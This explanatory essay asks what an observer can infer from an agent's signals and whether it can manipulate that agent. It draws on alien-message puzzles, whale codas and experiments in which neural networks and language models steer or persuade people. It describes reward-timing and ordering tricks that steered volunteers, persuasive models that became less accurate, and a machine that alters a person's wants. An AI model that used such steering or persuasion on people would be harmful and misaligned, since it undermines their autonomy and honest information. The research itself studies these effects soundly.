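titotal accepts that the first few frames would reveal a great deal. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre would move farther than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame could show that the apple is speeding up. After that the returns diminish quickly, because frame 2,001 looks much as the first 2,000 would lead anyone to expect. In a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera records hardly more than a toy one.

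The apples also give a misleading impression of gravity. According to Newton, all masses attract each other, but the attraction between apples is tiny. If two 100-gram apples were half a metre apart, with no other forces acting on them, each would move only about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. A slight breeze would move them more. On film, two apples fall side by side with no visible attraction between them.

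An observer who saw an object fall on video but knew nothing about the Earth would have simpler explanations than an enormous mass out of sight. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in the laboratory with heavy balls and a delicate balance that he shielded from draughts. Astronomers needed precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing near the sun to find evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity over Newton's.

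Some readers replied that Einstein's equations might be about as simple as Newton's if we had to write both out from scratch, in which case a preference for simplicity wouldn't rule out Einstein's. Others thought that titotal had underestimated how much the shadows and drops of water in a picture reveal about light. These replies make it more plausible that a superintelligence would think of general relativity, but they don't explain how three frames could make the theory much more probable than its rivals. titotal is right that the superintelligence couldn't deduce the theory, but Yudkowsky made the weaker claim that it would have the theory under consideration.

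titotal reveals at the end of the essay that both example pictures, an apple and some grass, were computer graphics that used neither theory of gravity. A very clever observer who deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed. One reader answered that the observer could still reason about whoever made the picture and chose to show it. That is fair, but it changes the subject from how apples fall to what the sender is like.

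The distinction between thinking of a hypothesis and having evidence for it also applies to hypotheses about minds. An observer might think of the correct account of a sender's desires on the first day and still have no reason to prefer it to many others.

### Would evolution produce similar minds?

Nick explicitly allowed one exception to the argument, which was that evolution might lead to similar minds on different planets. The psychologists Geoffrey Miller and Peter Todd argued for a version of this in 2017. They expect intelligent organisms everywhere to face similar challenges in their physical and social surroundings, such as finding things, avoiding harm and signalling to rivals or mates. Evolution may later reuse the resulting mental abilities for abstract thought, but traces of their original purpose would remain.

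An animal that feeds on berries has to decide when to leave one bush and look for another. If it leaves too soon, it wastes time travelling, and if it stays too long, it wastes time looking for the last few berries. This doesn't depend on the colour of the bushes or how many legs the animal has. A descendant that searched for ideas instead of berries might still abandon a line of thought once it stopped yielding much.

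An argument like this can give the observer a prior. If evolution could produce only 64 of the 1,024 psychologies, the observer would begin with 6 bits of uncertainty instead of 10. But the 4-bit reduction would come from biology, and would be mistaken if the biology were wrong. Life on Earth is also our only example, so we can't check how often evolution elsewhere arrives at the same solutions.

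Döbler and Carbon (2024), in *Inferring their minds and analysing our beliefs*, take a more cautious approach to what they call exopsychology, the study of extraterrestrial minds and of people's ideas about them. They argue that any sender we could detect must have survived, must be able to reshape its surroundings, and must live somewhere that allows it to build things. It must also behave in a way that our instruments pick up and that we recognise as somebody's doing. They add that the sender probably belongs to a social species, because technology on that scale is much easier to build and maintain with cooperation and teaching.

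We can infer that senders meet these requirements because we won't hear from anyone who doesn't. We can infer much less about what they want. Döbler and Carbon object to inferring extraterrestrial behaviour directly from human behaviour. In 1975 Michael Hart argued that since humans have colonised new places, at least one other species would have spread through the galaxy. Since none has, he concluded that extraterrestrials don't exist. Döbler and Carbon answer that "possibility is not probability". Even humans differ in whether they long to explore or would rather stay at home.

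They conclude that the exact make-up of an extraterrestrial mind remains unknown. An observer could be fairly confident that a sender avoids harm without having any idea what would harm it.

### Puzzles that people set each other

People have tested themselves on imitations of alien messages. In 2022, *Contest an alien message* challenged readers of the forum LessWrong to find the process that had generated a mysterious file. The aim was to see whether reasoners with ordinary limits could do anything like what the people in Yudkowsky's story do. Readers had two weeks and, working together, solved it in two days.

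The file turned out to be a list of 2,095 numbers that begins with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. The rule for extending the list takes two neighbouring numbers, x and y. If either is above 2 or below −2, the rule adds half of x to the end of the list and moves along by one number. Otherwise it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x, and moves along by two. The next five numbers are therefore 0.65, 1.05, 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. Readers noticed that some numbers were half of earlier ones and that others came in pairs with opposite signs. A reader called harfe used such clues to write a short program that reproduced the file exactly.

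In *Alien message contest solution*, the organiser counts this as a point in favour of intelligence but says the puzzle was too easy. The numbers were in a standard computer format, and the file recorded everything the process did, whereas a real signal would probably show a small part of something much larger. The organiser also notes that a cryptographic random number generator would easily make such a puzzle nearly impossible to solve. A short program would still explain the whole file, but nobody could find it in a reasonable time. Mutual information measures what a signal could reveal to someone with unlimited computing power, so in practice an observer may learn much less.

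The solution described the process but did not explain why anyone had sent the file. The file's format was a better clue to the sender, since it suggested a person with an ordinary computer. According to the organiser, the story about aliens probably led many readers to reject this format despite the evidence for it.

Readers of a harder sequel, *Challenge a much more alien message*, discussed how easily human habits get into supposedly alien messages. Most formats for pictures and sound leave out whatever people can't see or hear. An alien who received a compressed photograph could therefore learn something about human eyes from what it left out, which supports Marcello's point about the film.

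An observer who receives a message as a string of bits usually has to find its shape first. The message that the Arecibo radio telescope beamed into space in 1974 had 1,679 bits, which can form a rectangle with more than one row and column only if they are arranged 23 by 73. *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) describes a more general method, which recovers the number and size of a message's dimensions by looking for order in the bits. An observer could use it without knowing anything about the sender, but would get only a picture, which would still have to be interpreted.

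Heller (2018), in *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media*, tested whether people could understand the pictures. He posted 1,902,341 bits on social media, which form seven pages of 359 by 757 pixels. Two pages teach the reader to count, and another defines a unit of length from the wavelength of the imaginary radio signal. The number 6.048 × 10³⁴ appears above a picture of an alien. Multiplying it by a unit of 4.05 × 10⁻³⁵ metres gives the alien's height, 2.45 metres. Within about five weeks, Heller received 66 correct solutions, about half of them from people who had worked independently.

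The solvers also found the aliens' lifespan, 180 years, and the age of their star system, but Heller had helped them by asking six specific questions. He acknowledges that the sender and receivers in tests like this usually have similar cultures and education. They know what a portrait is, for instance, and expect a caption to describe it. Earlier, the astronomer Frank Drake sent a binary message to the colleagues who had attended a small conference with him. Only one replied, with a picture of an olive in a Martini glass.

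A more recent test left the meaning of its message open. In May 2023, a spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message that the artist Daniela de Paulis and a small team had designed. About 5,000 volunteers worked on it. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), they extracted the message from the radio data in ten days, but Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli took another year to decode it. The Chaffins ran the extracted picture through a cellular automaton until it showed five amino acids, which living things use to make proteins.

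The designers confirmed that this was the right picture, but people still disagree about what it means. Nicioli explains in *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded* (2024) that the amino acids break up and scatter if the animation runs one way, and form from scattered pieces if it runs the other way. Ken Chaffin wondered whether it showed life spreading through the universe, while his daughter suggested that the aliens might just be saying hello.

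The volunteers had the correct picture and shared a planet with its designers, but still couldn't tell from the picture what the imaginary aliens wanted to say. This doesn't prove that nobody could ever discover a real sender's purpose, since Green Bank Observatory's *When aliens call who will answer the phone* quotes de Paulis saying she wanted to encourage several interpretations.

### Translating without a dictionary

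A long record of communication gives an observer more evidence than a single picture. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues asked when a program could translate a language without any translated sentences to learn from. They had whales in mind, and counted a translation as correct if it matched what an imagined mermaid fluent in both languages would say.

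The program compares many possible translators and picks the one whose English output is most plausible. For example, it might have some English sentences about which animals eat which, and receive three Welsh ones: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" is in all three, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and the only English sentence that repeats an animal is "sharks eat sharks". "Eog" is then probably "salmon", which sharks also eat, and "bennog" is probably "herring".

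For random networks of facts like these, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, the share of mistranslated sentences is very likely to be at most

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

where n is the number of concepts in English, r the number in the other language, d the average number of connections per concept in English, α the agreement between the two networks, and m the number of sentences received. More sentences shrink the second term but not the first. Halving the agreement makes the first term four times as large, so the network would need four times as many connections per concept to make up for it.

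A richer language is easier to translate because mistranslating one word makes other sentences implausible. If a program wrongly translates "reef" as "ocean basin", it will soon produce a sentence about sea turtles in the deep ocean, where they don't live. To keep its output plausible, it would also have to mistranslate "turtle", then the word for whatever the turtles eat, and so on.

However, some mistakes are never discovered. If the only facts in a language were that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it would have the same structure as the English game of rock, paper, scissors, but A could be any of the three. Millions more sentences of the same kind wouldn't settle which one it is. We could change all three words together without making any sentence less plausible, just as we could change Ada's beliefs and desires together without changing what she chose. Goldwasser and colleagues mention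 that two beings might talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

The theory also needs a prior for what the speakers are likely to say. The researchers suggest obtaining one from a language model trained on a lot of text about animals. If whales often said things that no human would expect, this prior would assign the correct translation a low probability. The proofs do not account for how long the search for a translator would take, and the supporting experiments used small artificial languages.

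*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) studies the same problem for codes that AI agents develop among themselves. These agents are convenient test cases because researchers can check a translation against a record of what the agent was responding to when it sent the message. That check would be impossible for a sender known only from its signals.

All these methods assume that a word keeps its meaning from one sentence to the next. The University of Oxford's *What extraterrestrial and AI communication could share in common* describes a code without this property. When the sender repeats a word, as in "I like like", the receiver completes the sentence from a shared model, and the completion changes the model. The same repetition would therefore mean something else next time, and an outsider might hear only noise. Such a code could be very compact, but a single error would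 corrupt everything after it. Simulated agents also tend to settle on fixed conventions, so a sender who wanted strangers to understand an interstellar message would have good reason to use a stable code.

### What sperm whales' clicks reveal so far

Sperm whales exchange codas, which are short patterned series of clicks. Biologists know how the whales live and can watch what they do, so they are not wholly unknown senders. In 2024, researchers analysed almost 9,000 recordings and identified 156 distinct codas (Infobae, *El mar habla*, 2026). The codas differ in rhythm, tempo, small timing adjustments that whales make to match each other, and extra clicks.

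In 2025 the linguist Gašper Beguš and colleagues sped up recordings of whale codas and found patterns that resemble vowels. In a 2026 paper they said these patterns combine with timing in a way comparable to the tones of Mandarin, where a change of pitch can turn "mother" into "horse". But in a Gizmodo report reproduced by SoylentNews, they warn that the meanings of codas "have not been established". Whales may use these patterns to convey meanings, but we can't tell whether they do from the patterns alone.

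Beguš and two other researchers also trained a program to generate realistic codas, then examined which features of the sound it treated as important. Maier (2026) explains in *Listening to the Deep* that this can suggest which features might matter to whales. It can't show what those features mean, because the program learned only from sound.

Maier mentions about 22 types of coda, of which the two most common make up around two-thirds of recordings. A coda's type can therefore carry at most about 3 bits of information on average, whether about the whale's mind or anything else. *Music of the Deep* (2026), an acoustic study, used 1,952 codas from 63 recordings. At 3 bits each, their types would carry less than 6,000 bits, compared with the 4 million in a single grid in Yudkowsky's story. The codas' vowel-like patterns and fine timing could add more information, as could a record of who was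 present and what they did next.

An outsider can learn what a signal means from that kind of record. Sperm whales communicate differently when ships are nearby (Baisas, *Sperm whales change how they communicate when ships are nearby*, 2026). They might be talking about the ships, but they might also be frightened or trying to make themselves heard. Belugas in Quebec's St Lawrence estuary use very high-pitched signals that engine noise doesn't drown out, according to Infobae, so a change in sound near ships need not be about the ships. Researchers could play recorded engine noise with no ship nearby to help separate these explanations.

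Beguš hopes his team will understand and be able to use about 20 sperm whale expressions by 2031, including verbs for diving and sleeping. Biologists can check the meanings of those verbs by watching whether the whales dive or sleep. An expression for wanting to dive would be harder to identify, because a whale that wants to dive might still stay at the surface with its calf.

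## Can an observer manipulate an agent without knowing its psychology?

To manipulate an agent, an observer needs to know how it would respond to something the observer can do, but often doesn't need to know why.

The example of Ada and Ben shows when the reasons for an agent's behaviour matter. Each would pay up to 10 coins for an umbrella. Ada thinks the chance of rain is 20% and would value the umbrella at 50 coins if it rained, while Ben thinks the chance is 50% and would value it at 20 coins. Suppose a shopkeeper can choose whether to show them a weather forecast, and both believe any forecast they see.

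| Forecast the customer sees | Most Ada would pay | Most Ben would pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 60% chance of rain | 30 | 12 |
| 40% chance of rain | 20 | 8 |

If the forecast is 60%, the shopkeeper should show it to both customers and doesn't need to know which is which. If it is 40%, the shopkeeper should show it to Ada and hide it from Ben. Their past purchases are the same, so the shopkeeper can't use them to work out who should see it.

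The shopkeeper could find out by showing a customer the forecast once and seeing what they offer. An offer of 20 coins would also reveal how much the customer values an umbrella in the rain, provided the customer believed the forecast. But the shopkeeper doesn't need to know that value to repeat the trick.

An observer who knew an agent's whole policy could manipulate it without knowing its reward function. Any reward function fits any policy when paired with a suitable planner, but all the pairs that fit the whole policy predict the same response to every input, so the observer would choose the same manipulation whichever pair they used. In practice, nobody has seen the whole policy, so a manipulator has to predict how the agent will respond to something new. They could use a theory of the agent's mind or a large record of how similar agents respond.

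### Steering people with a fitted network

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used the second approach. They trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task, then trained a second network to steer the first towards a chosen goal. The second network needed far more practice than human volunteers could have provided. Finally, they used it on new people.

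In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares. If the square they chose paid, they saw a smiling face worth one cent. Before each choice, the steering network decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over 100 choices, so it couldn't give the target more rewards than the other square.

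The network got round this limit by timing the rewards. It typically began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once a person had settled on the target, it assigned rewards to the other square, where the person was unlikely to find them. If someone tried the other square, got nothing and seemed about to return to the target, the network used up one of the other square's rewards on the next turn.

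The second task had 350 trials. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one, which appeared 10% of the time. The steering network could change only the order of the shapes, and had no information about how a particular person was doing. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, where people in the training data had made more mistakes. It didn't put them all there, presumably because people can stay alert for a short period.

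The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round a person received 20 units and could invest some of them with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to return. One steering network played the partner and was meant to earn as much as possible. It repaid a lot at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. Another network was meant to equalize the two players' total earnings. If a person invested 10 units, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, leaving each player with about 20.

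| Task and goal | People in the training data | New people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares: make people choose the target | 484 | 157 | They chose it 70% of the time (an even split would be 50%) |
| Key pressing: cause mistakes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order |
| Trust game: earn the most | 232 | 209 | Earned more than a partner that repaid at random |
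| Trust game: equalise earnings | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap than with a partner that repaid at random |

These results are good evidence that an observer can steer people without first working out what they want. The predicting networks had at most ten units in their main layer, and nobody built concepts such as belief or preference into them. They worked without information about whether people were playing for the cents or because they liked the smiling faces.

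A network that predicts people's choices can fairly be described as a theory of their psychology. Its internal state summarises what each person has experienced, and Dezfouli and colleagues say that what it captures can be seen as an implicit version of familiar cognitive biases. But the network never had to divide behaviour into goals and mistakes, which is the part of psychology that behaviour alone can't settle.

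The method did need a lot of suitable data. The training data came from humans doing the same task as the humans the researchers wanted to steer, and it recorded their responses to varied inputs. For the trust game, the researchers produced this variety by having the partner repay random amounts.

How well a steering network works depends heavily on whether its training data came from the kind of learner it faces. The researchers trained another network against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. It got the algorithm to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but it got the model of human choices to do so only 58.1% of the time. The network trained on that model succeeded 76.4% of the time against it and 55.2% against Q-learning. A strategy for one learner hardly worked on the other, even though people and Q-learning both tend to repeat actions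 that were rewarded.

Steering can also push people into situations the training data don't cover, where the predictions may be poor. This might partly explain why the target's share fell from 76.4% in simulation to 70% with real people, although the two groups of people may also have differed. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest collecting new data whenever a strategy fails, refitting the model and trying again. They expect this to work in many cases but haven't proved it.

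### Knowing enough about what someone wants

When an observer can't collect hundreds of responses to every possible input, estimating what the agent wants can help, because the same wants may explain its responses to many inputs. The estimate can be useful even if it is partly wrong.

Bergerault and colleagues, who studied rangers and poachers, call a reward function strategically identifiable when the rangers have enough data to choose a good strategy. An estimate that gives the same best responses as the true reward function is good enough, even if it is wrong in other ways. If the rangers overestimate the value of every part of the reserve by the same amount, they will still send patrols to the right places.

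Even this more modest aim can fail, as it can with the poachers Gus and Hal if the rangers never vary their patrols. The proof uses a more extreme pair, who respond identically to one strategy and in opposite ways to others. To illustrate such a pair, suppose the near café has live music on half of its mornings, and passers-by know this but can't hear from the street whether there is music today. For Ines, going in is better than walking past by 0.5 when there is music and worse by 0.5 when there isn't. For Jon it is the other way round. Both are noisily rational, with σ = 0.25.

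| Mornings with music | Ines goes in | Jon goes in |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 50% |
| All | 88% | 12% |
| None | 12% | 88% |

An owner who kept to the first schedule couldn't tell whether a customer was like Ines or like Jon, and couldn't choose a schedule that suited both. Whatever share of mornings had music, at least one of the two would come in at least 38 percentage points less often than under their favourite schedule. But if the owner announced music every morning, a single visit would multiply the odds that the customer was like Ines by more than seven.

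The owner could try every schedule, but rangers have too many possible patrols to try them all, so a model of what poachers want is more useful to them. In simulations of a wildlife reserve, Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm for choosing informative patrols did about as well as the alternatives or better. The researchers had to tell it in advance which features of the reserve might matter.

### Messages fitted to a personality

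Advertisers and political campaigns have tried to manipulate people by first working out their personalities. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, advertised its success at exploiting individual voters' psychological vulnerabilities. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes the method as inferring traits from people's online behaviour and writing messages to suit those traits.

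The first step is not very accurate. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, Michal Kosinski and colleagues predicted personality from the Facebook "Likes" of more than 58,000 users, and their predictions correlated with the results of a personality test at 0.29 to 0.43. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation between people.

Inaccurate predictions can still be profitable if an advertiser reaches enough people. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues published field experiments on Facebook with more than 3.5 million people. Ads that matched people's extraversion or openness to experience got up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than ads that didn't. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* describes the experiments as an impressive hint of what knowledge of personality makes possible. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson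 objected in 2018 that Facebook's system shows ads to users who are likely to respond rather than at random, so the people who saw matching ads may have differed in other ways from those who saw the rest. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference in clicks and purchases came from the match.

Language models have made it easy to write a different message for each personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write iPhone ads for people with particular traits. When the ad was aimed at extraverts, participants said they would pay about $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion. The figure for openness was $19, but was not statistically significant by the usual standard. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites a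 similar result for political ads, with small effects on individuals. Warnings don't seem to remove the advantage of targeted messages, according to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

### Personal messages and better messages

A manipulator with limited time could either study each person or write a better message for everyone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from both. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their opinions. When told only to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinions by an average of 8.34 points on a 100-point scale.

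| Change | Additional effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a program trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Having a conversation instead of showing one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

Telling the models to use facts and evidence increased their persuasiveness more than five times as much as personalising their messages did. The facts didn't have to be true, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

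Personalising had a small effect even though the models didn't have to infer anything from behaviour. People had stated and explained their opinions, and some versions also used their age, gender and politics. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes a possible explanation from Jacob Teeny and Matz. If people don't attach much importance to their demographic group or their existing opinion, a message tailored to either shouldn't persuade them any better, but one tailored to their personality or moral values might. The experiments didn't use personality tests, so they don't rule this out.

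A better-known result seems to favour personalising, but it doesn't isolate the effect of personalising. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without it. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to 64.4%. The comparison both adds the information and replaces a human with GPT-4, so either change could have contributed to the difference.

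A persuader who misjudges someone's psychology can do worse than one who ignores it. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation requests tailored to the recipient raised more money than general ones in one experiment but not in another. Requests tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both.

Personalising may sometimes work for reasons unrelated to reading the person correctly. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received these measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. Before people knew this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale in those conversations than in the others. Across the whole study, they moved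 towards its position in 53% of conversations with the measurements and 26% of those without.

The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. People may have found a more assertive chatbot persuasive, whether or not it had judged their feelings correctly. Wei and colleagues didn't test how accurate those judgements were. Giving the chatbot someone else's heart rate would have been a useful control, because any remaining advantage couldn't have depended on the person's own heart rate.

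A manipulator who cares only about actions may not need to change anyone's mind. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could get people to sign real petitions. A short conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but of the eight strategies in the second study, it increased signatures the least.

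The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both studies. The researchers compared only 15 versions in one and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. They also found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, while opinions changed mainly among those who didn't. Someone who wants signatures could therefore succeed by finding supporters and asking them to sign, without knowing why they support the cause.

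General messages like these still depend on knowledge of people. The writers know that their readers understand English, respond to evidence and can sign a petition. The experiments show that details about an individual add little once the manipulator knows how people in general respond.

### When does influence count as manipulation?

So far, "manipulation" has meant getting an agent to do what the observer wants. By that definition, a truthful café sign that draws in customers is manipulative. People usually mean something worse by the word, and it is hard to explain what makes it worse without saying what the victim wants.

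Armstrong and Mindermann propose defining what it means to "override" a person's reward function in terms of regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy. An agent overrides the reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their actions have high regret. They intend this definition to separate an informative ad, which helps people get what they want, from a manipulative one.

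Suppose Lena is saving for a house. She sees an ad with a false countdown and spends her savings on a watch. Three explanations fit everything she does.

| What Lena wants after seeing the ad | How she plans after seeing the ad | Does the ad override her wants? |
|---|---|---|
| The watch | Rationally | No |
| The watch | The ad controls her choices, which happen to suit her | No |
| The house | The ad controls her choices | Yes |

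Lena's behaviour doesn't favour the last explanation, though most of us would choose it. We have to decide what she wants and how well she plans before we can use the definition to judge whether the ad was manipulative. An advertiser could accept the definition and reply that the ad gave her a new desire, which she then satisfied.

The definition also has no natural baseline. If a friend could have made Lena a perfectly rational planner and didn't, the friend's inaction counts as overriding her wants. Conversely, taking control of her choices to make her save more efficiently would reduce her regret. Many people would object to such control mainly because it violates her mental integrity or self-determination, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge their model doesn't yet include.

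A well-meaning machine that is uncertain about what people want could even have a reason to change what they want. Suppose a machine expects Lena to achieve 40 out of 100 if it leaves her alone. It could make her spend some of her time pressing a button, which would reduce her progress towards the house only slightly, to 39.8. The machine is 99% sure that she would still want only the house, but assigns a 1% chance that she would then really want to press the button, in which case she would achieve 100. The expected score if it interferes is 0.99 × 39.8 + 0.01 × 100, or about 40.4, so the machine would interfere.

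So an observer can manipulate Lena using only a record of how people respond to countdowns. But showing that this was manipulation requires a view about her psychology that the record can't provide.

### Could people have manipulated the aliens?

In Yudkowsky's story about an alien message, people eventually talk the senders into giving them internet access, but for most of the story they can only receive messages. Until then, they are worse off than the café owner with a single music schedule, because the owner sees customers respond to that schedule, while the senders aren't responding to people at all.

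An observer doesn't need to identify an agent's psychology to choose the message most likely to manipulate it. If an observer could send only four messages, and each worked best on a different quarter of the 1,024 possible psychologies, choosing the right message would take only 2 bits of information, while identifying the psychology would take 10. Nick, the reader who doubted that a film of a falling rock could help anyone manipulate its makers, argued that too many psychologies would fit the film. That alone doesn't rule out manipulation, but his conclusion is still reasonable because a falling rock reveals very little about how the film's makers respond to messages.

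The later pictures, in which tentacled beings move objects and make signs, could be much more useful. If they show the beings reacting to one another in many situations, people could fit a model to those reactions and use it to search for promising messages, much as Dezfouli and colleagues did. They would have to assume that the senders react to strangers as they do to each other, and that the recordings are typical of their behaviour. Strategies that work on humans would be a poor substitute, since the strategy for people transferred badly to a simple learning algorithm.

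Once the senders explain how to reply, people can treat each exchange as an experiment. Thinking faster than the senders helps people learn more from each answer, but it doesn't get them more answers. Mistakes are also riskier here than they were with the steering networks, because the volunteers kept playing whatever the networks did, while a suspicious alien could stop replying. It would be safer to begin with harmless messages and learn how the senders respond before asking them for anything.
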